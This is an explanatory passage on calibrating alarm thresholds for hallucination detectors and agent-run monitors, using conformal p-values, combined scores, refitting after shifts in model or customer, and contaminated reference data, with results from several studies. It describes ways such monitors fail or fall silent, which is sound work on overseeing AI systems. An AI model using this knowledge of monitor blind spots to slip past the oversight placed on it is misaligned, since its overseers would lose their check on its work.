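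Suppose a team with a 1% failure rate wants half of its alerts to be correct. If the detector still caught 60% of failures, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.6%. The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the team would need at least 164 good runs to set that threshold. The detector would probably also catch fewer failures at such a strict threshold.

The best threshold also depends on how common failures are when it is chosen on labelled failures. Cherif chose thresholds that maximised F1 in one subject area and applied them to others. The small models hallucinated in 93% of answers to science questions and 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds from the areas with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would score 0.05. A threshold set at a quantile of the scores of good outputs keeps the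 same false-alarm rate when failures become rarer, although its precision still falls.

### Combining several scores without extra false alarms

A developer who cannot tell which score will work best may want to use several, but four detectors, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, could together flag up to 40% of good outputs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes a method that controls the combined false-alarm rate. Its four scores all measure agreement among 20 sampled answers: semantic entropy, a variant of it, word overlap between the answers, and a "spectral" score from a graph of their similarities.

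The detector first computes a conformal p-value for each of the *K* scores, then sorts them from smallest to largest. It raises an alarm if, for any *j*, the *j*-th smallest is at or below

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac1i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, which matters because they all use the same samples. The margin $\epsilon$ allows for chance variation in the reference set. With four scores, $\alpha$ at 10% and $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Suppose the sorted p-values are 0.015, 0.018, 0.08 and 0.30. The smallest is above its limit of 0.01, but the second is below its limit of 0.02, so the detector raises an alarm. Two moderately unusual scores can therefore trigger an alarm together when neither would alone.

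With a large enough reference set, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ with a probability the developer chooses. The required size is large, but it does not depend on the model or the questions. Li and colleagues state that their default of 1,000 good prompts is too few for the guarantee, and they also test 5,000. Their experiments do not test the guarantee itself, because they tuned the constant in the formula until the false-alarm rate reached the intended level.

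Combining scores mainly protects against choosing a bad one. At a 10% false-alarm rate, word overlap caught 66% of Llama-2-13B's hallucinations on CoQA but only 30% on TriviaQA, while the combined detector caught 71% and 86%. The spectral score alone beat the combined detector for Mistral-7B on both question sets, and for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics.

These detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. A prompt counts as good only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers match the correct one by ROUGE-L, so the samples for a good prompt necessarily agree with each other. A prompt that the model answers correctly 15 times out of 20 counts as a hallucination. The labels therefore partly measure agreement among the samples, which the scores also measure.

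### When new runs differ from the reference

All of these guarantees depend on a new good run being equally likely to take any rank. That condition fails if, for example, new runs are longer than the reference runs and so have more chances to reach a high score. The p-value does not show whether this has happened.

A change inside the system can make a threshold unreliable. Conformal methods can also produce a set of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. According to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), that rate fell to 74% when the other agents in a multi-agent system all gave the same wrong answer. The question was unchanged, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not have detected the problem.

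*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compared ways of setting alarm thresholds for models that control robots. A conformal threshold on the highest score met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% of those on new tasks. The paper's own method gives no threshold when the data cannot support the requested limits, so the operator at least knows there is a problem.

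For LLM agents, the clearest example of a threshold losing its meaning comes from Dubey's test of moving a monitor between models. Dubey fitted the monitor to runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. With the old reference, the monitor's scores barely ranked failed runs above healthy ones, so adjusting the threshold alone could not have repaired it. Moving the monitor from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B also reduced it to chance, but the AUROC after refitting was only 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect.

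On AFTraj-2K, the outside collection in which most failed runs end soon after the failure begins, Dubey's monitor still tended to score failed runs above good ones, with an AUROC of 0.745, but its alarm threshold was useless. Set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about what flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. If the scores of good and failed runs followed normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with that AUROC would catch about 24%. Failed runs evidently scored somewhat higher than typical good runs, but rarely high enough to trigger an alarm. A team could still use such scores to decide which runs to read first.

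A threshold can also stay within its false-alarm limit by never raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trained monitors on the outcomes of agent runs and set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. Of 48 monitors, 25 raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. The monitors sort runs into a few levels of risk, and too many successful runs had reached the highest level. If 15% of successful runs reach that level, for example, flagging it would exceed the 10% limit, so the monitor must flag nothing. On τ²-bench, where the levels separated runs better, one configuration flagged 8.8% of successful runs and caught 83.7% of failures.

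### A change of customer

Sometimes the signal itself weakens, and fitting a new reference cannot restore it. Naagarajan and Streif ran the same Llama-3.1-8B agent on τ-bench with two models simulating the customer, and fitted a separate reference to the successful runs with each model.

| Simulated customer | Runs | Successes | Text embedding, AUROC | Activations, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 | 21 | 0.805 | 0.781 |
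| Qwen2.5-32B | 150 | 13 | 0.547 | 0.810 |

The text score went from good to almost useless, while the activation distance barely changed. The text score uses only the agent's messages, so the customer's style must have affected it through the agent's replies. Each AUROC is imprecise because there were so few successes, but the larger collection of 660 runs, also with the Qwen customer, gave nearly the same results. A text detector that works with simulated customers may therefore work less well with real ones, who vary much more than two language models do.

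### Refitting and imperfect references

Defenders of reference sets reply that refitting takes little effort. Dubey's monitor takes seconds to refit and needs at least 15 healthy runs. Minor changes may not require refitting. When Naagarajan and Streif raised the sampling temperature of their airline agent from 0 to 0.7, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793 and a new one 0.814. They do not report the change in the false-alarm rate, which could have been much larger.

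A reliable threshold requires more reference runs than a good ranking does. With only three successful runs in the reference, the activation distance had an AUROC of 0.803, not far below its result with all 21. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, increasing the reference from about ten successful runs to 50 raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. But with five successful runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so a detector limited to 10% false alarms could never flag anything.

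Instead of refitting at intervals, a system can adjust its threshold after every case. *Green SARC* (2026), which sets upper bounds on the cost of agents' work, tested this after a switch from short conversations to long ones. A fixed bound covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so it was needlessly loose. An adaptive method restored coverage to 90.0%. It changes the permitted error level $\alpha_t$ after each case:

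$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held. With $\alpha$ at 0.10 and $\gamma$ at 0.02, a failure lowers the level by 0.018 and a success raises it by 0.002, so the two balance when one case in ten fails. The method needs to know the outcome of each case. A cost is known as soon as the work is finished, but someone may have to check a customer's refund by hand to learn whether it was right.

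A few failures in the reference do less harm than one might expect. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that the false-alarm rate with $n_0$ good cases and $n_1$ failures in the set used for the threshold is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

where *F* is the expected share of those failures that score at or below the threshold. Take 95 good runs, 5 failures and a 10% limit. If all the failures score above the threshold, the bound is 5.3%, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but also misses more failures. If they all look ordinary and score below it, the bound is 10.5%, hardly worse than intended.

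This result assumes that the failures affect only the threshold. If they also affect the score, they can reverse the ranking. They may have affected the score in the test by Agnimo and colleagues, where most answers were wrong.

Deleting the highest-scoring reference runs without checking them is worse than leaving the failures in. If a developer removes the top five of 100 runs that were all good, a 10% threshold set on the other 95 would flag about 14 of the original 100. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring cases, perhaps 50, and removing only the confirmed failures. In their experiments on general anomaly-detection data, this improved detection without raising false alarms above the limit.

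Routine updates can introduce the same mistake. If a team refreshes its reference using only runs that raised no alarm, it removes the most unusual 10% of good runs each time. The detector then flags 19% of good runs after one update and 27% after two. The new reference should include flagged runs that a reviewer found to be good.

### What to do with an alert

The right response to an alert depends on how often alerts are wrong. Naagarajan and Streif recommend ranking runs with the detector for human review and choosing the threshold from the number of alerts a team can handle. If reviewers can read 30 runs a day, they can take the 30 highest-scoring runs, and the exact false-alarm rate matters much less. Naagarajan and Streif also advise keeping the alerts in the audit trail, because a company could otherwise use the detector to discard failed runs quietly.

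Stopping a run saves computation but loses some good answers. On the MATH problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the accuracy, so the gain was small. The gain was larger on the best dataset, where E-valuator kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Stopping makes most sense when the next step, such as a payment, could do damage and a person can decide whether to continue.

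Automatic retries can do more harm than good when most alerts are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the detector flags 32 failures and 95 good runs. Suppose retries fix 16% of the failures, the rate Dubey measured for retrying without a hint, and spoil 10% of the good runs. They would then fix about five runs and spoil nine or ten. Dubey's more successful retries followed checks that had flagged no correct runs, so they could not spoil any. When the agent also received the details and values behind the failed check, it fixed 36% of the failures, no better than when it was told only which check had failed.

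AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* covers agents that store facts in a shared memory, where one invented fact can mislead every agent that reads it later. It advises developers to score each output against its source material and reject or flag those below a threshold, with stricter thresholds for safety-critical work than for creative tasks. It also recommends that a second model check the facts in important outputs before the system stores them. After an alert, the system should warn the other agents and mark everything the agent stored in that session for checking, so that a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a lost result.

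AWS presents this as good practice but gives no measurements of how well it works. It also tells teams to review their detection logs regularly and adjust the thresholds. Those logs contain only the outputs the detector flagged, so a team can use them to find false alarms but not missed failures. To estimate how many failures the detector misses, the team also has to check a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.
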